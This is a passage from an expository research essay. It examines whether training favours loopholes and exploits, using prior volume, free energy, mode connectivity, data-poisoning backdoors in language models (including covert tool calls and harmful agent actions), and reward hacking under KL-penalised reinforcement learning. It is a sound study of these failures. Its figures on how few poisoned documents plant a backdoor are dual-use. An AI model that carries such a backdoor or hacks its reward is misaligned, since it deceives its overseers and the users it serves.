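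A network can do well on this task by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. This shortcut fails on "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which introduced the 100 networks, found that their accuracy varied widely on sentences designed to expose the shortcut.

Juneja and colleagues used only ordinary sentences to measure the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair of networks. The networks fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between the groups.

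| | Larger group (88 networks) | Smaller group (12 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Sentences that expose the shortcut | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The groups clearly differed in strategy, but neither had learned the task as intended. Guessing gives 50% on the second test. The larger group tended to use another shortcut, based on grammatical structure. The smaller group also did slightly worse on ordinary sentences, so its strategy fit the task slightly less well.

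Sharpness was a poor guide to which strategy a network used, but the plain distance between the weights was a good one. The barriers may therefore partly reflect how far apart the groups are. When Juneja and colleagues tried to align the units within each attention head, the algorithm left them in their original order, so the groups are probably not reordered versions of each other. However, the search did not include the rotations that Theus and colleagues later found necessary.

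On a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, the researchers followed the networks during training. Networks near the center of a group moved further into it, while some near the edge of the shortcut group drifted toward the other group. Longer training would therefore not have stopped most of the networks that used the shortcut from using it. On a third task, judging grammar, only one of 48 networks was separate from the rest, and it generalized better than they did.

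Curved paths with nearly constant loss still joined the two groups of sentence-judging networks, but networks along these paths did badly on the sentences that expose the shortcut. Juneja and colleagues infer that training finds the better strategy even though the low-loss region contains many networks that use the shortcut. This is evidence against the volume hypothesis if shortcut networks fill most of that region, but the paths don't show that they do, because a path has no volume.

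The groups also depended on the pretrained network and the training method. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, showed no clear groups, although its barriers were about as high as BERT's. With BERT, training the last layer alone before the rest removed most of the grouping. The 88-to-12 split is therefore specific to one combination of network and method, and doesn't indicate how much volume each strategy has under random initialization.

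### Networks that follow a planted cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, had more control over the strategies their networks learned. They added a small box to photographs, in a position that indicated the correct label. Networks trained on these images mostly learned to find the box, which is easier than recognizing the object. Networks trained without boxes learned to recognize the object.

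Lubana and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network, but no straight ones, even after reordering the units. They conjecture that if no symmetry can remove the barrier between two networks, the networks must use different features of the input.

Solutions that work differently can also have no loss barrier between them. In a linear model, a mixture of any two perfect fits is also a perfect fit, whatever features they use. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that straight-line mixtures of two large language models also work well, even though one answers directly and the other reasons at length first. So the absence of a barrier is not good evidence that a model has avoided an exploit.

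The researchers then tested whether fine-tuning on images without boxes moves a network to the other strategy. With small or medium learning rates, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its starting point and kept relying on the box. Large learning rates produced a barrier and removed this reliance, but they probably also destroy much of what the network has learned. Networks trained only on images whose boxes revealed the label changed strategy even at small learning rates, because they had learned nothing else that could help.

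Lubana and colleagues forced the change by adding two terms to the loss. One rewards a barrier between the new network and the old one on images with boxes. The other makes the network's average internal response to each class the same with and without boxes. The table shows results for networks trained first on data where 60% of the images had boxes, then on 2,500 images without them.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added terms |
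|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, object changed (share following the box) | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network looked fine on clean images but still followed the box when one was present. The added terms removed this dependence on the box almost completely. They worked less well on a task with 100 classes, where a network trained on 90% boxed images still followed the box 46% of the time. The method also requires images known to be free of the cue, so it can't protect against a flaw nobody has noticed.

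### Whether a loophole has its own volume

Curved low-loss paths make it doubtful that "the intended solution" and "the loophole" occupy separate regions, though arguments about exploits often compare their volumes as if they did. If such a path joins the two, they belong to one connected region, and the behavior changes from one to the other somewhere along the path. A measurement that defines the region by loss alone may therefore include networks of both kinds.

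The comparison still makes sense if we define the regions by behavior. The set of all weights that fit the training data and follow the box has a well-defined prior volume, regardless of how many pieces it has or how they are connected. Mingard and colleagues' method defines regions this way by grouping networks by their outputs, which separates the two strategies as long as they differ on some of the test inputs.

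Connectivity matters more for whether training can move between strategies. Even a posterior sampler may not get from one strategy to another in a realistic time when a path of constant loss connects them. If the passage between two wide regions is half as wide as they are in each of 1,000 directions, its cross-section is smaller by a factor of about 10^301, and a randomly moving network would almost never enter it. Volume may therefore be a poor guide to the outcome when training begins from a network that already uses or avoids an exploit.

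Evidence from large language models is still indirect. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares weight updates in runs that learned to exploit the reward with those in clean runs. The main directions of the updates changed much more in the runs that learned exploits. Restricting updates to directions from a clean run delayed the exploits on mathematical tasks, which suggests that reaching them required movement in other directions. But comparing update directions does not show whether a loss barrier separates the exploit from the intended solution, or which of the two has more volume.

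## When a better fit outweighs a smaller volume

If training sampled from the Bayesian posterior, we could calculate how much better an exploit-like solution would have to fit the training data to make up for a smaller volume.

### The odds of a loophole

Let *H* be the region of parameter space where the network uses a loophole in the training signal, and *I* the region where it does the task as intended. If the total training loss *L* is about the same throughout a region, the region's posterior mass is its prior volume *V* times exp(−*L*). Dividing one mass by the other gives the odds of the loophole against the intended solution:

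$$\frac{P(H\mid \text{data})}{P(I\mid \text{data})}=\frac{V_H}{V_I}\,e^{L_I-L_H}=\frac{V_H}{V_I}\,e^{nd}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples on which the loophole fits better, and *d* is its average gain on them in nats. Examples that both solutions fit equally well cancel out.

If the two solutions fit every example equally well, the exponent is zero and the odds equal the ratio of the volumes. If the loophole fits worse overall, the exponent is negative, so if the loophole also has a smaller volume, both factors lower its odds. If the loophole fits better, each further flawed example multiplies its odds by e^*d* on average, and enough of them will outweigh any fixed ratio of volumes.

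The toy unit with 27 settings shows the reversal on a small scale. After its two training examples, "always 0" has 12 times the volume of AND. If the likelihood allows for noisy labels by giving probability 0.9 to a label that matches the function's output and 0.1 to one that doesn't, each mislabeled example (1,1)→1 multiplies the odds of AND over "always 0" by nine. After one such example, "always 0" is still 1.3 times as probable as AND, but after two, AND is 6.75 times as probable as "always 0".

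Now suppose the loophole has 10^1000 times less volume than the intended solution and gains 0.5 nats on each flawed example.

| Flawed examples | Gain in fit (nats) | Odds of the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10^−1000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 10^−566 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 10^−131 |
| 4,605 | 2,302.5 | about even |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 10^86 |

Only about 18 more examples shift the odds from 100 to 1 against the loophole to 100 to 1 in its favor.

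The gain per example depends on how confident the intended solution is. Suppose the loophole gives a probability of 99% to the label that the flawed signal rewards. If the intended solution gives that label 60%, the gain is ln(0.99/0.60), or 0.5 nats. If it gives the label only 1%, the gain is 4.6 nats, and the two solutions have even odds after 501 examples.

Correctly labeled examples that expose the loophole have the opposite effect. Suppose developers add 600 of them to the 5,000 flawed examples, and the loophole loses 4.6 nats on each. The total loss is about 2,757 nats, more than the 2,500 it gained. Including its smaller volume, the loophole is then behind by a factor of about 10^1,112.

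The ratio of volumes is the hardest number to obtain in practice. Huang and colleagues estimated a ratio of at least 10^10,000 between a single region that generalizes well and one that generalizes badly. A fit that is better by half a nat per example would offset a ratio of 10^10,000 after about 46,000 examples. But an error of 1,000 orders of magnitude in the ratio moves the crossover by 4,605 examples, and estimates from random directions can easily be that far off. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting when a particular loophole will appear.

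An improvement in fit can also be too small to make up for the lost volume. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le trained a linear classifier with 785 parameters on 800 images with random labels from two classes. With weak weight decay, it memorized the labels. A perfect fit raises the log likelihood above that of guessing by at most 800 × ln 2, or about 555 nats, and the estimated penalty for the smaller volume was larger. Guessing had the higher posterior probability at every strength of weight decay. With correct labels, the same classifier was far more probable than guessing over a range of strengths.

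### Free energy and the amount of data

A fixed ratio of volumes is a simplification, because the region of weights that fit well shrinks as the dataset grows. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes this with the free energy of a region, which is minus the logarithm of its posterior mass before normalization:

$$F=-\log\int e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\;nL+\lambda\log n$$

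In this formula, *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss per example (evaluated at the region's best point in the approximation), *φ* is the prior density, and *λ* is the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks. A region with lower free energy has more posterior mass.

The fit term *nL* grows in proportion to *n* because every example adds its own loss. The complexity term grows much more slowly. Weights whose average loss is *c* above the best have a total loss *nc* above it, so the posterior multiplies their density by e^(−*nc*). Only weights with *c* below roughly 1/*n* keep much of their density. They occupy a volume of about (1/*n*)^*λ*, and the negative logarithm of that volume is the complexity term, *λ* log *n*. Doubling the dataset therefore doubles the fit term but adds only about 0.69*λ* to the complexity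 term.

If a loophole has the lower average loss and the higher coefficient, the two solutions have equal free energy when

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\lambda_H-\lambda_I}{L_I-L_H}$$

For example, suppose one training example in ten has the flaw and the loophole lowers the loss on each of those by 0.5 nats, so its average loss is 0.05 nats lower. If the loophole's coefficient is also 100 higher, the crossover comes at about 19,800 examples, about 1,980 of them flawed.

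This calculation assumes that the flaw stays equally common as the dataset grows. If the number of flawed examples is fixed instead, the loophole's total gain is fixed too, and the outcome depends on whether adding clean data still shrinks the loophole's region in parameter space. It may not, because clean data doesn't constrain weights that matter only on flawed inputs. A fixed number of flawed examples might then be enough for training to pick the loophole, however much clean data there is. Experiments with poisoned language models have found roughly this.

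The exploit may also be the solution with the larger volume. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) consider a simple solution that is misaligned, meaning it doesn't do what the designers want, and a complex one that is aligned. With a small enough dataset, the posterior can favor the simple solution even if it fits the data worse. If the roles in the last example were reversed, the intended solution would become the more probable one only with more than 19,800 training examples.

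### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the free-energy formula on a network small enough for them to calculate some of its learning coefficients exactly. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. Only one input is nonzero at a time. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In the main solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one of the six inputs, while a hexagon represents them all.

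| Solution | Average loss | *λ* | Cost of large weights under the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The hexagon fits better but is more complex, and it needs larger weights, which are less likely under a Gaussian prior. Setting the two free energies equal gives a crossover at 601 examples. Without the penalty for large weights, it would be at about 445. Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets of each size. The samples switched from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, so the formula predicts the posterior well for this model.

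The formula predicts SGD less well. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting near solutions with four-sided polygons. In a set of 30 runs, only a minority moved from one solution to another. When they did, the loss fell and the estimated learning coefficient rose, in the order the formula suggests. But SGD never moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable under the formula at 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the regions around such solutions may be far apart or separated by high barriers. For two of the moves SGD did make, they could not establish whether the posterior makes the same move at any dataset size.

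The posterior also changes as the dataset grows, while SGD's parameters change as it takes more steps on the same data. Chen and colleagues only conjecture that each jump during training has a counterpart in the posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) refers to growing evidence that local search finds the solutions the theory favors, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes this connection as a central open question.

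### Transformers that switch to a better fit

In somewhat larger networks, a similar formula closely describes the course of training once researchers fit its constants. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on several kinds of task. In one, the network receives the colors of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next color. It can memorize the urns used in training and identify which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the color proportions from the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns. Memorizing fits the training data better but is more complex.

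With a moderate number of urns, the transformers first learned the general method and later switched to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues modeled the log odds of memorizing after *N* training steps as

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

where Δ*L* is the advantage of memorizing in average loss and Δ*K* is its extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs. After they fitted three constants to 11 training runs, the predicted probabilities had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with how closely the transformers' outputs matched each method.

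Because of the exponent 1 − *α*, evidence accumulates more slowly than in an ideal posterior, where it would grow in proportion to *N*. If *α* were 0.5, a memorizing method with twice the extra complexity would take four times as long to prevail. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty, so they memorized more readily.

The close match supports a tradeoff between fit and complexity, but not specifically volume as the measure of complexity. A program that compresses well need not have a large volume in a transformer, and the fitted constants could absorb some of the difference. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) saw the same switch from a general to a specialized solution. They did measure the learning coefficient, and their measurements supported the same explanation.

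### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying correct ones. The model's policy *π* gives a probability to every possible output. To keep the policy from drifting too far from the starting policy *π*0, a common method maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

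where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. This resembles the free energy, which, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives, equals the average training loss under the posterior plus the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. Both objectives balance performance against distance from a starting distribution, but one concerns outputs and the other weights.

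To find the best policy, consider a slight increase in the probability of output *y*. It changes the objective at a rate of *r*(*y*) − *β*(ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*0(*y*)) + 1). At the optimum, this rate must be the same for all outputs, because otherwise moving probability from one output to another would improve the objective. Solving for *π*, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in a short proof, gives

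$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a posterior in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A smaller *β* makes the same reward count for more.

If all exploiting outputs earn one reward and all intended outputs earn another, the odds of an exploit equal its odds under *π*0 times exp(Δ*r*/*β*), where Δ*r* is the exploit's extra reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar condition for whole strategies. The strategy with the highest reward dominates once Δ*r*/*β* is sufficiently larger than the log of the initial odds against it.

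Suppose the starting policy exploits a flaw in one of every million outputs, and exploiting it earns one extra unit of reward. At *β* = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of exploiting the flaw by about 22,000, and the best policy exploits it in about 2% of its outputs. At *β* = 0.05, the reward multiplies the odds by about 485 million, and the best policy exploits the flaw in 99.8% of its outputs. The odds are even at *β* = 0.072.

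This formula doesn't include the number of examples, unlike the one for supervised learning. Training for longer can bring the policy closer to the optimum, but it doesn't change the optimum. The formula also doesn't include the exploit's volume under random initialization, so if earlier training has made an exploit fairly common, it doesn't matter that randomly drawn weights would almost never produce it. But an output with zero probability under *π*0 keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Without a penalty (*β* = 0), the best policy produces only the outputs with the highest reward, however rare they were at the start.

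The weights still affect how a policy develops. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) prove a free-energy formula in which regret replaces the loss. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy. They tested the formula's predictions by training a network to move a mouse through a grid to a piece of cheese, which was most often in the top-left corner.

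| Stage | Behavior | Average estimated *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese | 329 |

If training had stopped in stage 2, the network would have learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. More training corrected this because the simpler policy earned less reward. But if a loophole earned more reward than the intended behavior, further training would lead toward the loophole. The stages did not always appear, and at some settings training skipped stage 2. The proof also requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same start, which rules out many environments with chance events.

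### Learning speed as a rival explanation

All these formulas give the odds for an ideal sampler or optimizer that can reach any solution. Actual training is a local search, and it may not reach the best solution if no path of improvement leads there. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between choosing a bad target distribution and failing to approximate the chosen one.

If a training run samples 100,000 outputs and the policy doesn't drift toward the exploit for other reasons, an exploit that appears in one output in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing. Training then can't reinforce it, even at *β* = 0.05, where the best policy would use the exploit almost every time. Similarly, in supervised training, gradient descent will not move the weights toward a loophole if no small step in that direction lowers the loss, however large *nd* is.

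The blog post *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* proposes that training favors solutions it can learn in small steps that each lower the loss. Suppose one solution lowers the loss only when 15 weights are all right, while another needs 20 weights but splits into two parts of ten that each lower the loss on their own. If each weight has a one in ten chance of being right, the 15-weight solution has 100,000 times the volume, so a posterior sampler would favor it by that factor when the losses are equal. But a search that can keep the first useful part it finds needs only about 2 × 10^10 guesses to reach the 20-weight solution, compared with 10^15 for the other. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, but it should also find a solution more easily when it can learn the parts separately.

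On this account, the total gain *nd* matters less than how the gain is spread across the steps toward a loophole. Training may find a loophole with a tiny volume early if each step toward it earns a little more reward, but may miss one with a large volume if it requires several changes that bring no benefit separately.

The evidence in the post comes from small networks. In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and either was enough to determine the label. The network learned to use both at comparable rates. In another, a network learned modular addition through several circuits, which are groups of weights that each perform part of the calculation. The circuits mostly formed one after another, but two or three often formed together, which would not be expected from a purely greedy search. Neither experiment compared learning speed with volume, and according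 to the post, the shape of a basin also affects how easily training finds it, so both accounts could be partly right.

Training can also produce a network that uses both *H* and *I*, as the images with two cues show. Suppose each cue identifies the class of 90% of the images with certainty, independently of the other, and leaves the network guessing among ten classes on the rest. The average loss is then 0.23 with one cue and 0.023 with both. Over 10,000 examples, the total loss is about 2,070 nats lower for a network that uses both cues than for one that uses either alone. If a loophole and the intended method similarly make up for each other's errors, a network that has learned both may fit best.

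## Backdoors learned from a few hundred documents

A backdoor is a behavior that a network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can install one by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples of the behavior to it.

Backdoors are a good test of the volume account because random weights would almost never contain one. A network that fits ordinary text could respond to a meaningless phrase in many ways, and a backdoor requires one specific response. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested triggers on language models trained without poisoned data, and none of the models gave the backdoor's response. Yet training readily produces a backdoor when having one lowers the loss on some of the data.

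### The same number of documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained half of them on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each setup with three random seeds.

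The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, the rise was above 200 at every model size, even though the poisoned documents were a much smaller share of the larger models' training data.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
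|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The larger models differed from the smaller ones in both size and amount of clean data. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor worked about equally well. This test covers only a fourfold range of clean data at each size.

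Their fine-tuning experiments used datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference. According to a formula they fitted to the results, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, though they warn that other formulas could fit about as well. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, and it passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried.

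*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in models with 1 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

### A Bayesian reading

The near-constant number of poisoned documents may make sense if we treat training as a posterior sampler. Under the odds formula, which weighs a better fit against a smaller volume, each poisoned document then multiplies the odds of the backdoor by a roughly fixed factor. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so networks with and without the backdoor predict them almost equally well, and they barely lower those odds.

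Suppose networks with the backdoor have *K* nats less log volume than networks without it, and fit each poisoned document *d* nats better on average. Suppose also that they fit each of *n* clean documents *δ* nats worse. The odds are even when the number of poisoned documents is

$$m=\frac{K+n\delta}{d}$$

If *δ* is zero, *m* doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. With *K* = 3,000 and *d* = 20, for example, 150 poisoned documents are enough to offset a volume about 10^1,300 times smaller. If the backdoor adds just 0.001 nats of loss per clean document, a corpus of 100 million clean documents raises *m* to 5,150. Doubling the corpus then nearly doubles *m*, so the share of poisoned documents matters more than their number.

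The experiments did not test this interpretation directly, but if it is right, the share of poisoned data should matter when clean data bear on the behavior. A comment on the forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* uses the same argument to explain why the post's attack depends on that share. The attack shifts a model's behavior broadly instead of using a rare trigger. According to the comment, clean examples "push back" against a broad shift, but not against a backdoor whose trigger they never contain.

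Results on general corruption are compatible with this. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without using a trigger and found that perplexity on clean text rose as a power of the corrupted share. This measures damage at different shares but doesn't test whether the share or the number of corrupted documents matters.

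*SilentCall* (2026) varied both the number and the share of poisoned examples in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. No run learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at around 1,000. The share showed no steady relation to success, but clean examples kept the behavior conditional on the trigger. This also fits the Bayesian account, since clean data are strong evidence against a network that produces the behavior on every input.

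A solvable model in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) shows how clean data can limit even a triggered behavior. The model represents the trigger as a shift of size *α* in one direction of the input, applied to a small share *π* of the examples in one class. Clean inputs also vary at random in that direction, so giving it any weight adds some error on clean data. In a linear classifier, the best weight for the trigger direction is roughly proportional to *πα*. Adding the trigger to an input changes the output by that weight times *α*, so the change is roughly proportional to *πα*². If the poisoned share is 100 times smaller, the trigger must therefore be ten times as strong for the same effect.

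If the network can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the effect is proportional to *πα*⁴, and the trigger only has to be about 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the language-model results. But their theory assumes unlimited data, where only the share is defined, so it doesn't explain why a fixed *number* should be enough.

### Where training departs from an ideal sampler

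Unlike an ideal posterior sampler, the training runs in these experiments had a learning rate and were sensitive to the order of the data. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

When Llama was fine-tuned, twenty poisoned examples could install the backdoor at the start of a run but not at the end. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this. In pretraining, the model needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches. They suspect that the number of updates on poisoned data matters as well as the number of examples.

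Networks also lose backdoors. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, and in one fine-tuning experiment, enough clean data reduced the success rate almost to zero. A posterior sampler that still counts the earlier poisoned documents should keep a backdoor if clean text provides no evidence against it.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve volume, is that each poisoned example moves the weights a little toward the backdoor, and clean examples seldom move them back because they don't contain the trigger. The backdoor then appears after a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, and a lower learning rate raises that number. The near-constant number of poisoned documents is therefore compatible with the volume account but isn't strong evidence for it.

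The Bayesian reading also does not specify how prior volume changes with model size. For *m* to stay about the same from 600 million to 13 billion weights, *K*/*d* must too, and Souly and colleagues measured neither *K* nor *d*. A larger model might have more ways to implement a backdoor, but it also has more ways to work without one. It may also learn more from each example.

Some poisoned examples are also more effective than others. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compared different sets of poisoned examples in three fine-tuning setups, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, target behavior and number of poisoned examples fixed within each. Success ranged from 3% to 80%. A posterior sampler could also show this variation, because *d* can differ between examples, but the variation means that no single number of examples is a general threshold.

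### The curvature around backdoored networks

If backdoors occupy little volume, backdoored networks might sit in sharper minima than clean ones. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found sharper minima in backdoored networks that classified small photographs, with 10% of the training images poisoned. Late in training, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, was clearly higher in the backdoored networks than in a clean one. For four kinds of backdoor, it was between 564 and 716.

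They then fine-tuned the networks on clean images with a penalty on curvature. The largest eigenvalue fell below 3, the backdoors' success rate fell from 100% to under 3%, and ordinary accuracy fell by about two to four percentage points. Since the method penalizes curvature directly, the fall in curvature doesn't show that the backdoor caused the sharpness.

Karim and colleagues also argue theoretically that the loss on poisoned images can change more abruptly than the loss on clean ones. But this only raises an upper limit on the curvature, and the actual curvature at a minimum can be far below that limit.

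*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, found more mixed results. Backdoored networks were usually in flat regions of the loss on clean images, but the results on poisoned images varied. The two studies also conflict on ANP, a defense that disables suspect units. Karim and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of only about 8 to 11 after ANP, whereas *BackdoorBench* found that ANP made the loss sharper on both clean and poisoned images. *BackdoorBench* concludes that more study is needed on how to measure sharpness accurately and how sharpness relates to performance.

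Neither study estimated volume, and the largest eigenvalue is a poor guide to it. The image experiments also used a far larger share of poisoned data than the language-model experiments. As with memorized examples, averaging the loss over all the data dilutes the curvature in directions that affect only the poisoned examples. With 0.00016% of the data poisoned, this curvature would be 62,500 times smaller than with 10% poisoned, so a backdoor learned from 250 documents might leave no visible sharpness in the average loss, although its effect on the total loss would not be diluted.

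### Harder behaviors

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in Souly and colleagues' study, describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". These behaviors, such as writing gibberish or changing language, require little judgment. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* asks whether more sophisticated behaviors require more poisoned data. The higher threshold in *SilentCall*, where the backdoor makes an agent call tools covertly, suggests that they may, although its training setup also differed from those of the experiments with thresholds near 50.

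Hu and colleagues tested a harmful action in models trained to operate a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 500,000 documents, then trained the models in three more stages on clean data. The table shows the share of prompts on which a model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights | Trigger occurring naturally in requests | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
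| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so size itself seems to have helped, though results varied widely between random seeds. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model took the action on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare trigger. Souly and colleagues' models reliably learned to produce gibberish from a tenth as many documents. The lower success rate could be due to the harder behavior or to the later clean training, which their main experiments did not include.

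Larger models don't always retain more of what they learn from poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned text to shift models' preferences without a trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. Both of these pretraining experiments used models with at most 4 billion weights, so they don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant beyond 13 billion weights.

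A more basic limit is that poisoned data specify both the trigger and the response, whereas a model has to produce an exploit of a reward signal before training can reward it. Suppose a model produces the exploit with probability *p* and the intended behavior otherwise. If the training data contain the exploit, the gradient raises its log odds at a rate proportional to 1 − *p*, which is close to its maximum when the exploit is rare. If training rewards the exploit only when the model produces it, the average rate is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 10^−6, with the same learning rate and one unit of extra reward, the second rate is a million times smaller. A few hundred documents can therefore teach a behavior that the model would almost never discover through its own attempts.

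## Reward hacking and narrow misbehavior in language models

Reward hacking is the usual name for exploit-like behavior in reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it occurs when training pushes a policy toward responses with high predicted reward without correspondingly high true value. The predicted reward, or proxy reward, can come from a model of human preferences, a fixed rule or another language model acting as a judge.

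Some researchers think that reward-hacking policies sit at sharp maxima of the proxy reward, where a small change loses much of the reward. If they are right, developers could discourage hacking by steering training toward flat maxima, even without knowing how the proxy is flawed. A few experiments support this, but in another line of work the undesirable behavior is the flatter solution.

### Reward, weights and prior volume

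People call an exploit "sharp" or "small" in several senses. A policy is sharp in reward if small changes to its outputs greatly lower the reward, and sharp in weights if small changes to its weights do. It is small in prior volume if randomly drawn weights rarely produce it.

A reward maximum can be sharper with respect to a network's outputs than with respect to its weights, or the reverse, because the network determines how far its outputs move when its weights change. Suppose a network with a single weight *w* outputs *cw*, and the reward falls by ½*k*(*cw* − *a*)² when the output differs from the best value *a*. The curvature is *k* with respect to the output and *kc*² with respect to the weight. These are 100 and 1 if *k* = 100 and *c* = 0.1, but 1 and 100 if *k* = 1 and *c* = 10.

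Prior volume also depends on where the maximum is. If *w* has a standard Gaussian prior, a flat maximum that covers the range from 4.5 to 5.5 has a prior volume of about 3.4 in a million. A maximum at zero that is one-hundredth as wide has about 1,200 times as much prior volume.

The studies of reward hacking and narrow fine-tuning described below measured sharpness in reward or in weights. None of them measured prior volume.

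### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues give the most detailed argument that flatness protects against reward hacking. They measure the accuracy of a proxy reward *r* by how well it predicts which of two responses is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of preferences, the probability that response *a* beats response *b* is

$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

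The Bradley–Terry loss is the average negative log probability that the reward model assigns to the winning response. The researchers calculate this loss on pairs of responses from the current policy, because a reward model that is accurate on its training responses can be inaccurate on those the policy produces later.

Their argument has three steps:

1. Penalizing the size of the gradient steers training toward maxima that are flat in weights.
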